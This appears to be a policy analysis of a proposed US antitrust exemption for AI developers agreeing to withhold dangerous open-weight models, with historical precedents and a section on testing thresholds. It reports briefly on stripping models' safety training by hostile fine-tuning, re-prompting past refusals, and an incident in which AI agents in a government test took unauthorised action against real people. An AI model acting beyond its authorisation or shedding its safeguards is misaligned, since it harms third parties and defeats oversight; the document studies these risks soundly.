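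The omission could hurt companies outside the agreement. Section 3(a)(2) covers limits on "artificial intelligence", not only on the signatories' own models. Three developers and a cloud company might agree not to host a fourth developer's open-weight model, and claim that they were limiting its deployment. Their only purpose would still have to be safety, and courts generally read antitrust exemptions narrowly. But a small developer that lost its hosting could not cite a sentence in the bill that forbids the arrangement.

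### Four developers and a start-up

Four developers each have a new model that is unusually good at biology. Two sell access through their own servers and never publish weights. The other two publish weights regularly and earn money from hosting and support. Outside testers remove the models' safety training and give the models to people with no laboratory experience, who then plan the production of a pathogen much better than people using a search engine.

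The developers agree that for six months none of them will publish the weights of any model that exceeds a certain score on this test. All four will keep selling access, with filters on biological questions. They have to compare test results before settling on a score, and section 3(a)(1) covers those conversations as long as nobody discusses prices or costs.

Their lawyers send the notice on a Monday. It names biological weapons as the risk and gives the test, the score, the six-month period and the exception for hosted access. The restriction begins on Tuesday. The Justice Department does not reply, which does not count as approval.

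A start-up sells software that helps small drug companies plan experiments. It fine-tunes downloaded models and runs them on its customers' computers, because the customers won't send confidential research to an outside server. One of the open-weight developers had promised to release a new model in the spring. When the four developers announce their agreement, the start-up has to keep using an older model while its larger competitors pay for access to better ones. It sues all four for treble damages and asks the court to end the agreement.

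The start-up can easily prove that an agreement exists, because the developers have announced it. It can call the agreement an output restriction and argue for the per se rule. Proving its loss is harder because the download would have been free, so the start-up has to estimate the customers it lost or the extra cost of a substitute. The two closed developers also argue that they would never have published their weights, and that their promises therefore caused it no loss.

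That last argument is risky for the closed developers. In a federal antitrust case, each participant in an illegal agreement can be liable for all the trebled damages, so they could have to pay for blocking a release that only a rival had planned. The start-up could also ask why they signed. If they gave up nothing, the agreement's main commercial effect for them was to keep two competitors' free models off the market.

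### Can a closed developer prove an exclusive safety purpose?

Much depends on how a court measures an "insubstantial part". The bill refers to the part of the *action* that serves other purposes, so the court could examine the agreement term by term. In the example, every term seems to serve safety. The restriction covers only the weights of models that exceed the score, and it expires. On this reading, the closed developers may profit from the agreement without profit being its purpose.

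A court could instead examine why each developer signed. The bill also partly supports this approach, because each developer must prove that it acted in good faith. The start-up's lawyers would then look for evidence such as a board presentation predicting extra revenue, or a sales manager's message celebrating six months without free competition. One such message wouldn't necessarily decide the case, since employees of large companies have many different motives, but a pattern of them among the executives who negotiated the agreement would be very damaging.

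The term-by-term reading fits the definition better and makes the exemption more useful. If any expected profit defeated the defence, closed developers could almost never sign an agreement on weights, because having fewer open-weight rivals will nearly always help them. But the term-by-term reading would also protect a developer with cynical motives if its contract was well drafted. A sensible court would probably start with the terms, then use the internal documents to check whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

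Several facts would strengthen the closed developers' case:

- The testers finished their work before anyone proposed a restriction, and an independent laboratory could repeat the result.
- The score came from biologists who did not know which companies' models would exceed it.
- The closed developers applied the same test to their own hosted models and delayed or filtered them when necessary.
- The restriction ended on time, or sooner if someone found a way to remove the dangerous knowledge.

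The open-weight developers' signatures may be the best evidence, because signing meant giving up downloads, publicity and hosting customers, which is hard to explain unless they believed in the danger. This evidence would be much weaker if the closed developers had paid them to sign. A payment might be fair compensation for what they gave up, but it would also look like paying a competitor to stay out of the market.

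The open-weight developers might also prove their purpose when the closed ones could not. Each company bears its own burden of proof, but section 3(a)(2) protects agreements between "2 or more" entities that have the exclusive purpose. The bill doesn't specify what happens when only some signatories have that purpose. A court might protect those signatories and hold the others liable, or it might find that the whole agreement never qualified. An open-weight developer's lawyers would have to consider the second possibility before the company signed with anyone else.

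The six months would end long before a trial, too late for the court to help the start-up by ordering the release, so the case would be about money. That suits the developers if they mainly want to keep the weights private for those six months. It suits a smaller signatory less, because it might spend more on lawyers than it ever earned from the model.

The start-up might do better to complain to the Justice Department immediately. It could argue that withholding the weights for six months achieves little because another developer will publish a comparable model anyway. According to Just Security, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that in mid-2026 open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. If biology is similar, a comparable open-weight model could appear before the agreement expired. But the Attorney General would have to show that the agreement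 increased risk overall, and showing only that it failed to reduce risk would not meet that test.

On these facts, a closed developer could probably prove its purpose. Its case would be much weaker if the score also covered last year's models, if the four kept renewing the restriction without new tests, or if the developer raised its prices soon after its rivals stopped their releases.

### The earlier versions and the defence bill

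The sponsors first tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), proposed in June, differs from the July bill in ways that would matter to the four developers.

| | Latta amendment (June 2026) | Schiff-Banks bill (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects, for limits on release | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate strategies for limiting release | Coordinating, or entering into agreements, to limit release |
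| Who receives the notice | The Attorney General and the FTC | The head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division |
| When the government can stop the conduct | When either agency determines that the companies are acting in bad faith or are unreasonably anticompetitive | When the companies fail to prove their purpose, or the Attorney General shows that overall risk is likely to rise |

Under Latta's wording, the start-up could argue that the exemption covered the developers' discussions but not the resulting agreement. The developers would answer that exempting discussions of a strategy makes no sense if the strategy itself can still be punished. The July bill resolves this dispute by expressly mentioning agreements.

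The June amendment would also have made the protection much less secure. No exemption would apply once the Attorney General or the FTC determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". An agency's finding alone could apparently remove the defence in private lawsuits as well. The amendment does not make clear whether the companies would then owe damages for what they did before the finding, so a cautious lawyer would assume that they might.

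Schiff and Banks filed a Senate amendment to the defence bill on 13 July, printed in the Congressional Record pages that begin with *Senate Resolution 801* (2026). It combined Latta's narrower wording on release with notice to the Attorney General alone. The Senate ordered the amendment to lie on the table, which kept it on file for possible consideration and did not mean senators had rejected it. Ten days later the separate bill appeared with the broader wording.

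*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. It is still unclear whether the final act for fiscal 2027 will contain one. The House passed its version in July, and ASA, a trade association, expected no vote on a compromise until after the November elections, according to its bulletin *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). As of early December, the two chambers had not released the final text.

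Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had by then approved adding three bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Eastland doesn't mention an antitrust exemption, but a report about chips might well have left it out.

If the defence act omits the exemption, the separate bill has little time left to pass, because the current Congress ends in early January 2027. After that, sponsors would have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which puts Schiff and Whitesides in the majority. Whitesides will also co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety. According to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026), the companies were seeking a broader exemption in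 October, one that would cover a coordinated slowdown of development, and the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging".

### Protection without a new statute

Until Congress acts, developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, or ask the FTC for a similar advisory opinion. Just Security objects that both often take months, which is too slow for researchers who have just found a vulnerability in several companies' models.

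Delay is a smaller problem for an agreement on weights. The four developers could agree on a test and a score well before any model reached that score, and ask for a letter then. A favourable letter would greatly reduce the chance of a federal prosecution, but it would not stop the start-up from suing, and the department could change its position later.

The Justice Department and the FTC could also make a general statement about AI, as they did about computer security in 2014. Companies had been reluctant to warn competitors about cyber threats, so the agencies jointly announced that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of that information. Congress still decided that companies needed a statute and passed one the following year.

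A similar statement would help the four developers compare their test results, but it probably wouldn't help them agree to withhold weights. Such an agreement takes a product off the market, whereas companies that warn each other about a danger can still sell what they like. The enforcers could say that they would tolerate these agreements too, but that would go well beyond what they said in 2014.

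New guidelines on collaboration between competitors could cover both steps. The agencies asked for public comments on a replacement for the guidelines they withdrew in 2024. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute were among those that urged them to address AI security. The new guidelines could give worked examples, such as a six-month limit on the release of weights that fail an independent test. Judges might find the guidelines' reasoning persuasive but would not have to follow it.

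The National Cooperative Research and Production Act's limit on damages would be more reliable protection than any guidance, because it binds courts. Just Security argues that the Act's notification procedure rarely suits AI security work, because researchers need to cooperate quickly and informally. That objection hardly applies to the four developers, who have time to write a formal contract. But the Act excludes output restrictions, so they could use it to develop the biological test together but not to agree to withhold the weights of models that fail it.

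### How commitment adds to the antitrust risk

How much of this protection developers need depends on how firmly they want to bind one another. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out the options in its four-version scheme, which Felstead later analysed. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some work, and the other developers, once notified, pause related work too. They study the danger, add safeguards, and resume only when the model meets agreed safety conditions.

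The paper is about pausing research and development, but its steps also work for limiting the release of weights. If a model failed a test, its developer would withhold its weights, and the other developers would withhold the weights of comparable models.

The antitrust risk rises with the degree of commitment. If developers pause only under public pressure, none of them can rely on the others. A statement like the one from 2014 would be enough to let them warn one another about failed tests. The four developers have signed a contract because they want to rely on one another, and they need the bill to exempt it from antitrust law.

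Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall somewhere in between, because a court could still treat them as a single agreement, particularly if every developer knew the others had signed. If the Schiff-Banks bill were in force, the auditor would still be valuable because the closed developers could show that an outsider with no product to sell had designed the test, chosen the cutoff score and decided which weights exceeded it.

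## What happened when other industries received an exemption or a mandate?

The Schiff-Banks bill has precedents. In 1990 Congress exempted the television industry from antitrust law so that broadcasters could agree on guidelines about violence, and in 1996 it added a mandate. Whole industries wrote their own rules on wages and competition under a 1933 statute. A 1950 law protects agreements that the government sponsors, and federal officials used it for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. These three cases give some idea of how companies use permission to cooperate and what their competitors do in the meantime, but they cannot establish a general rule, and none involved a product that could not be recalled after release.

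### Broadcasters agree on guidelines

In the early 1960s the three national television networks considered a joint effort to reduce television violence, and Attorney General Robert Kennedy promised to protect it from an antitrust challenge. He resigned before the effort produced any result, according to the UCLA Center for Communication Policy's *1997 television violence report* (1997).

The Television Program Improvement Act of 1990 gave networks, producers and the main trade associations a statutory antitrust exemption to agree on voluntary guidelines to reduce the harm from televised violence, according to OpenJurist's *47 USC 303c*. The exemption did not protect any agreement that resulted in a boycott, and it applied only to conduct in the three years from 1 December 1990, according to Justia's *2017 US Code* (2017). The Schiff-Banks bill sets neither limit on agreements to withhold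 weights.

The networks took two years of their three-year exemption to agree on anything. In December 1992 they issued 15 guidelines, including ones against excessive gore and scenes that glamorised violence. The guidelines were voluntary, and there was a financial incentive to stretch them because stations set their advertising rates by audience surveys in February, May and November. In May 1993 the networks' new television films included *Ambush in Waco* and *Murder in the Heartland*, and some of that month's films showed murders in graphic detail. Senators summoned the executives, who promised to do better. In June all four networks (Fox had by then joined ABC, CBS and NBC) agreed to broadcast warnings before violent programmes.

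Congress was not satisfied. Education Week's *Chronology of Television Violence* (1993) records that Attorney General Janet Reno threatened federal action in October 1993 if the television industry did not act immediately. The exemption expired on 1 December. Early the next year, with ten bills on television violence pending, the broadcast networks agreed to an outside monitor but not to a ratings system or blocking technology, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

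### Did television become less violent?

The networks paid the UCLA centre to monitor violence in their programmes, but the contract gave the centre full control over its methods and conclusions. Its researchers judged violence in context and reported an improvement. Five series on the four networks frequently raised concerns in the 1995–96 season, and two did in 1996–97.

Researchers on the National Television Violence Study came to a different conclusion. They found that the number of prime-time broadcast programmes containing violence rose by 14% over the three years they examined (Dougherty 1998, *Study*). Across network prime-time and cable programmes together, the share containing violence rose from half in October 1994 to two thirds in June 1997 (Gladstone 1998, *Tv Violence*). The cable industry's association paid for this research (Walsh 1998, *Study Finds Violence Is Prevalent in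 Children’s TV Shows*), and cable companies might have had an interest in making broadcasters look bad, but the researchers also found an increase on basic cable.

Both teams could be right, since a network can cut back on gore while showing fistfights in more programmes. Neither team measured the exemption's effect, because both began monitoring after it had expired and could not compare the networks before and after the guidelines.

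The UCLA report has better evidence about newcomers. UPN and WB started in January 1995. In 1996–97 they had three series between them that frequently raised concerns, more than the four established networks combined, although each broadcast on only three nights a week. UPN had promoted one evening's programmes as "Lethal Wednesday". The researchers were not surprised that new networks used harder material to get noticed.

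A small AI developer could win users in the same way by publishing weights while its larger rivals withheld theirs. The consequences would be worse, because a single weight release can undo every other developer's restraint, whereas UPN's violent programmes did not cancel out the restraint of other networks. A network that received complaints about a programme could also edit it or move it to a later hour the following week, but a developer cannot change or withdraw a weight file that thousands of people have copied.

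### Was the television exemption necessary?

The guidelines probably reduced competition very little. When the exemption was about to expire, the association of independent television stations asked the Justice Department whether it could continue its own programme of guidelines and warnings. All its members and 53 other stations had adopted the guidelines or had policies consistent with them. About ten weeks later, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Response To The Association Of Independent Television Stations, Inc.'s Request For Business* (1994) said that the department had no present intention of challenging the programme. The department compared the guidelines to product safety standards and thought they might even increase demand by reassuring parents.

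This supports the officials who doubt that AI developers need a statute, at least for discussions and loose guidelines. But the department relied heavily on each station continuing to choose its own programmes, and developers that contract to withhold weights give up the equivalent choice of whether to release them.

The department also distinguished a case it had brought against the National Association of Broadcasters, whose code barred advertisers from promoting two or more products in a commercial shorter than a minute. In 1982 a federal court held that this rule was illegal per se. The government argued that the rule held down the supply of advertising time to raise its price. A plaintiff would say that an agreement to limit the release of weights is more like the advertising rule than the violence guidelines, because it takes something off the market.

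### The V-chip mandate

Congress returned to television violence in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Act required new televisions with screens of 13 inches or more to contain a V-chip, a device that reads a programme's rating from the signal and blocks programmes a parent has ruled out. Congress did not order broadcasters to show less violence. Such an order would have been much harder to defend under the First Amendment.

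The V-chip blocks television programmes based on their ratings, so it needed a rating system. The provisions reprinted in the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) *Excerpts from V-Chip Legislation* gave the industry a year to create a voluntary one. The FCC would step in only if the industry failed to do so or produced an unacceptable system. Three weeks after the law took effect, television executives met President Clinton and agreed to rate their programmes, which the broadcast networks had refused to do two years earlier.

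They then argued for more than a year about the content of the ratings. The version that appeared in January 1997 gave only a recommended age, while parents' groups and many legislators wanted separate labels for sex, violence and language. In July most of the industry agreed to add them. In return, key members of Congress promised not to pursue further legislation on television content for at least three years. NBC refused to use the new labels, even after one member of Congress hinted at challenging the licences of its affiliated stations.

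The FCC (1998) accepted the ratings in March 1998, and the V-chip requirement applied to all new sets of the specified size from January 2000, almost four years after the Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (2011), a 2007 survey found that only 15% of parents had used the V-chip. Only 28% of parents with children aged two to six knew that the rating TV-Y7 meant suitable for children aged seven and over, and 13% thought it meant the opposite. The FCC concluded in 2007 that both the V-chip and the ratings had limited effect.

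The mandate covered every manufacturer, including any that would never have joined an agreement, and it did not expire after three years. But it is hard to compare with the exemption, because the guidelines concerned what broadcasters showed, while the V-chip only helped families avoid it. The threat of legislation seems to have moved the networks further than permission to cooperate did, and even a binding law can be weak when a stronger version would restrict speech.

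A similar compromise would not work for weights. The closest equivalent to the V-chip would be a rule that developers must build safeguards into any model they publish. Parents who turn on a V-chip want it to work, but someone who downloads a model to make a weapon wants to remove the safeguard and usually can.

### Industry codes under the New Deal

The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 went much further than the television exemption. Many of its supporters hoped to end the Depression by raising prices and wages. Trade associations drafted "codes of fair competition" for their industries, and once President Roosevelt approved a code, companies that followed it were exempt from antitrust law. Each code had to protect collective bargaining and accept minimum rates of pay and limits on hours. Many codes also restricted price cutting or output.

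Hundreds of manufacturing industries obtained codes. A code bound even companies that had not signed it, and violators risked fines or imprisonment. The codes were therefore both an exemption and a mandate, because competitors wrote most of the rules and the government enforced them. Donald Richberg, general counsel of the agency that ran the system, argued that thousands of businessmen should know better than a small group of lawmakers what their industries needed. AI developers could make the same argument about capability thresholds, with some justification, but the businessmen were also well placed to know which rules would increase their profits.

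The recovery from the Great Depression was weak, and real wages in several sectors rose well above their earlier trend. Standard theory would have predicted a strong recovery with low real wages. Cole and Ohanian (2004), in *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression*, tried to explain this with a model of the whole economy in which firms limit competition and bargain with workers over pay. They and several other economists have concluded that the New Deal policies slowed the recovery. The mechanism is the usual one for a cartel, in which firms produce less and charge more than they would under competition.

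The model behind that conclusion combines restrictions on competition with stronger bargaining power for workers, so it does not isolate the effect of suspending antitrust law. The codes also overlapped with other changes, which makes a simple comparison of output before and after them unreliable. Neumann and Taylor, in *The Effect of Institutional Regime Change Within the New Deal*, divide the period into six regimes, including a separate presidential agreement on re-employment and a later labour law. Economists also disagree about how much the codes raised profit margins, since companies could cheat on provisions that were hard to enforce.

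The Supreme Court ended the National Industrial Recovery Act's system of industry codes on 27 May 1935, in *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*. The government had prosecuted the Schechter brothers, who ran slaughterhouses in Brooklyn, for violating the live poultry code for the New York area. The charges included selling an unfit chicken and letting customers choose individual birds. The Court ruled unanimously for the brothers. It held that Congress had handed over the power to make law with almost no standards to guide its use, and that the brothers' local sales were beyond Congress's power over interstate commerce. The Act was due to expire about three weeks later.

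The commerce ruling would pose little obstacle to a law about files that people download worldwide. The delegation ruling could matter if Congress let the leading developers set a threshold that bound all other developers. The Schiff-Banks bill avoids that problem because agreements made under it would bind only their signatories.

The economic evidence from the 1933 codes is less useful for judging an agreement on weights. Raising prices was one aim of the codes, whereas developers relying on the bill would have to prove that safety was their only purpose. Even an agreement made only for safety could raise prices, because customers who lost a free model would have to pay for access to a closed one. But the worst results of the codes came from applying them across much of the economy, and an agreement on a few dangerous models would be far narrower.

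### Agreements that the government sponsors

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a statute from the Korean War, also protects agreements among competitors, but only when the government has organised them. The procedure has several steps:

- The President, or an official acting for the President, finds conditions that may directly threaten national defence or preparedness for it.
- The official consults the Attorney General and the chair of the FTC, then gives public notice and meets industry representatives to develop an agreement.
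- The official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General must also find that neither a less anticompetitive agreement nor doing without one could reasonably achieve the purpose.
- While the agreement is in force, the government supervises it and announces the meetings held to carry it out.
- The agreement lapses after five years unless officials repeat the certification and the finding.

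A participant can then use the agreement as a defence against federal antitrust claims and claims under similar state laws. It has to prove that it followed the rules, and it loses the defence if it acted in order to violate antitrust law. By comparison, the Schiff-Banks bill would require only a notice to the Justice Department.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used section 708 when the pandemic caused shortages of medical supplies. On 12 May 2020, it announced an online public meeting for 21 May to develop an agreement (FEMA 2020). AdvaMed, a trade association for medical technology companies, asked to join the agreement. FEMA replied that it would invite relevant organisations "at the appropriate time", according to MedTech Dive.

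The U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* reported the Attorney General's finding that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) was published on 17 August, 97 days after the meeting was announced. FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement With Private Industry To Respond To Pandemics* (2021) explains that the agreement was meant to let the government share information with manufacturers and distributors and work with them to provide supplies quickly.

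FEMA then made separate plans of action for particular products. On 8 December 2020, FEMA (2020) announced that it was activating a plan for protective equipment such as masks. Justia's *Federal Emergency Management Agency May 28, 2021* (2021) lists four more, including one for diagnostic test kits. FEMA (2021) reported two half-hour meetings to implement the agreement, on 30 September and 7 October 2021. Under the five-year limit, the agreement would have lapsed in August 2025 unless officials renewed it.

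These dates show that the agreement was used, but they are poor evidence that it helped. The plan for protective equipment came too late for the shortages of spring 2020, and a list of plans and meetings is not enough to tell whether hospitals received more masks than they would have otherwise. The harm to competition is just as uncertain, because the Attorney General made the finding in advance.

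Officials could try to use section 708 for model weights without waiting for Congress to pass a new exemption. They would have to argue that dangerous weights threaten national defence, which is plausible for a model that helps people make biological weapons. They would also have to argue that withholding a product helps to provide for the national defence, which is harder. FEMA used section 708 to try to get more supplies to the people who needed them, and a developer harmed by an agreement on weights would say that the section exists for that sort of cooperation. It isn't clear how a court would rule.

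The Attorney General's finding would be a useful safeguard because someone outside the industry would have to consider whether a shorter restriction or a higher threshold would be enough before the developers withheld anything. A start-up that depended on open-weight models could also object to the proposal, instead of discovering the agreement after losing a promised release. Officials would presumably have to keep some test results private, since publicly discussing how a model helps make a pathogen could be dangerous.

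The slowness of a process like FEMA's would be a serious problem, because a company planning to publish its weights in three weeks could do so long before officials finished. Officials could prepare a general agreement in advance and add a plan of action when a dangerous model appeared, but FEMA took almost four months to go from its agreement to activating the plan for protective equipment. A hospital can still use masks that arrive late, but a plan to withhold a model's weights has to be in force before the developer publishes them.

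## Which route can set a sound threshold, and how soon?

A restriction on weight release can take effect soon enough and still fail because its capability threshold is wrong. It allows developers to publish dangerous weights if the threshold is too high, and it deprives users of harmless models if the threshold is too low. Whoever sets the threshold needs to know what a model could do for people its developer will never deal with, and developers and officials each have only part of that knowledge.

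### What the test has to measure

A company that sells access to its model normally tests it as customers will use it, with the safety training intact and filters on the questions and answers. Those tests understate what the weights can do, because an outsider with the weights can leave out the filters and undo the safety training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside teams can break the best defences with several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Each step is a small adjustment to the weights, based on a batch of examples. Some defences may hold for thousands of steps, but even an attack that long might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

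Outsiders can also add abilities by training the model further on the dangerous subject or connecting it to a search engine. Casper and colleagues describe a model that knew very little about biological threats but could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper. The test therefore has to cover the model together with whatever a capable outsider would add to it.

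In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish four kinds of user, from ordinary people who use the model unmodified to organisations with resources like the developer's own. They argue that testers should assume the strongest kind, because a professional team can remove the safeguards once and repost the model for everyone else. They conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of tested ability than a closed one. Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, helped write the framework. Its support for a stricter standard for open weights has some credibility because such a standard is against its commercial interest.

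OpenAI ran a test of this sort before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the model for misuse, and the model's performance improved, especially in biology. On average, it still performed worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed the results and decided that the fine-tuned model had not reached "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. "High" is the level at which OpenAI's own rules call for stronger safeguards.

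gpt-oss-120b sometimes scored almost as well as OpenAI's leading closed model, o3. On questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting in biology, it came within 1.2 percentage points, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Its slightly lower score is also limited reassurance, because OpenAI could monitor the people who used o3 but can't monitor people who run gpt-oss-120b on their own hardware.

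*The Open Weight Paradox* objects that fine-tuning is a weakness of closed models too. Researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples and less than $0.20, using OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. This is a good reason to apply the same test to closed models whose developers sell fine-tuning, but a weaker reason to relax the test for weights, since a company can screen its customers' training examples or withdraw the service.

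Testing after tampering also gives developers better incentives. A developer can meet a threshold for the model as released by adding a superficial layer of refusals, but needs a defence that lasts to meet one that applies after tampering. Tse and colleagues think the most promising defence is to remove hazardous material from the training data, which leaves less for an attacker to recover.

There is no standard way yet to run hostile fine-tuning tests. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer reported such tests before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also states that a worst-case assessment requires these tests, but that it is unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Any threshold that officials or developers set today would need a generous margin for error.

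### What developers know

A developer knows what it trained a model on and can test early versions months before release. It also has the skills to find out how much more capable the model could become with further training. OpenAI used its own training methods in the gpt-oss test, and a small government office probably could not have raised the model's capabilities as far.

Developers know much less about one another's unreleased models. An exemption would help by letting them compare results, but it wouldn't give them a reason to look hard for problems in a model they want to publish. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its most advanced open-weight series without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework.

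### What government testers know

Government testers can compare models from many companies, including foreign ones that would never sign an American agreement. They can also learn from intelligence agencies which groups want a weapon and which steps are holding them back. This matters for a threshold because help with a step that attackers have already mastered adds little danger. Some of this information is classified, so officials could not freely share it with four companies negotiating a contract.

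Officials can also keep their tests private, so that models don't learn the answers and produce misleading scores, as happens with widely used tests. The American government's testing centre worked with the company Scale AI on a set of 600 chemistry questions that no model is supposed to have seen. The best of about 30 models Scale tested answered roughly 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models usually answered questions even when they identified a possible harmful use.

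That centre is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It was called CAISI until the autumn of 2026 and is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story, reports a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). A mandate that relied on this office would need it to be much stronger.

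### Two government tests of open-weight models

The office has nonetheless done useful work quickly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, American testers and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers switched off the filters on the American closed models used for comparison, to measure what each model could do rather than what its developer allowed. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

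| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (previous open-weight leader) | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | Not reported | 6 and 7 for the best two |
| Taking full control of the target, on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome | 0 | Not reported | 20 on average |

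These results would be hard to turn into a threshold. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack once, so a rule requiring developers to withhold any model that can complete it would cover Kimi K3, but the model falls well short of a threshold of reliable success or full control of a target. Better testing would not settle which rule to use, because the choice depends on how much risk the public should bear, and neither hackers nor software engineers have special authority on that.

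The simulated network also had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the result may overstate the danger in practice. But the assessment was preliminary, covered only hacking and did not describe any attempt to improve Kimi K3 by training it further. It is best read as a minimum estimate of what outsiders could get from the weights.

AISI's own study of two earlier open-weight models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, has the same limitation. Testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers got round this by asking again. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of either model and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

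It would be better to base a threshold on a model's success for a given amount of money than on its success per attempt. In AISI's study, a full run at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can retry in private for about a dollar doesn't need a model that succeeds most of the time.

### Evaluators inside the companies

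Putting outside evaluators inside the companies could reduce the government's disadvantage. Dario Amodei has proposed giving them permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI supports the idea, according to Asianet Newsable. An evaluator with that access could notice a dangerous ability during training, long before anyone scheduled a release, and could ask why the company had dropped an awkward test.

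For now this access depends on the company's consent. Without a legal duty, the company could presumably choose sympathetic evaluators or end the arrangement after a damaging report. Confidentiality terms could also prevent evaluators from telling officials what they saw. The proposal came from a company that keeps its weights private, but a threshold for weight release needs evaluators at the companies that publish theirs, which have less to gain from giving them access.

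### Licensed auditors

Licensing verifiers would let the government decide who is qualified. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would report the most alarming results to the government. But developers would still hire the verifiers, and a verifier with a reputation for stopping releases might lose clients.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose. That is true of most of the evidence, though the government tests of Kimi K3 are an exception. The federation proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Evaluators paid through it would have less reason to please the companies they inspect.

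Auditors also need an agreed standard to audit against. On 24 November 2026 CAISSI asked for public comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026; "SI" is the administration's term for AI). Until such methods are settled, two competent auditors could test the same weights and reach opposite conclusions.

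Under both remedies, an auditor without secure facilities could cause some of the harm that the threshold is supposed to prevent, because a proper test means running a model with its safeguards off. During hacking tests, AISI gives models access to the open internet and disables some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that in one of these tests, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

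An exempt agreement draws on more expertise in running the tests, while a mandate draws on more in comparing companies and judging threats. Embedded evaluators would narrow the gap more than auditors would, because they would see a model earlier. Using evaluators or auditors does not require an antitrust exemption.

### How long does each route take?

People who compare the speed of laws and private agreements often have different stages in mind: creating the power to restrict release, using it for the first time, or revising the decision as models and defences change.

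| Route | Creating the power | First decision | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | FRONTIER Act: draft on 4 June 2026, introduced on 23 July, still a bill | A provisional order could take effect the day the Secretary serves it | A final order needs a new finding every 90 days |
| Agency rule | No delay if existing export law is enough | V-chip ratings: about two years from the 1996 Act to FCC approval | Usually another rule, though withdrawal can be quick |
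| Order to one company | No delay if existing export law is enough | As soon as officials know about the model and send a letter | The June 2026 controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days |
| Exemption, then negotiation | Cybersecurity: 20 months from agency guidance to statute. Schiff-Banks bill: introduced on 23 July 2026, still a bill | Television networks: two years to agree on guidelines | As soon as the signatories agree |
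| Guidance alone | No new law needed | Television stations: about ten weeks for a business review letter | At any time, including withdrawal |

The table mixes real cases with deadlines in a bill. Those deadlines are probably optimistic, because a new office would have to hire staff and the Commerce Department would have to license verification organisations before they could start work.

An order to one company is the fastest option. According to Just Security, the June controls lasted 18 days in total, which is less time than most bills wait for a hearing. But officials can issue an order only for a model they know about, and they have to decide with only the evidence they can collect in a few days. The Kimi K3 assessment was finished a week after the model's release, and it was possible only because Moonshot offered access before publishing the weights.

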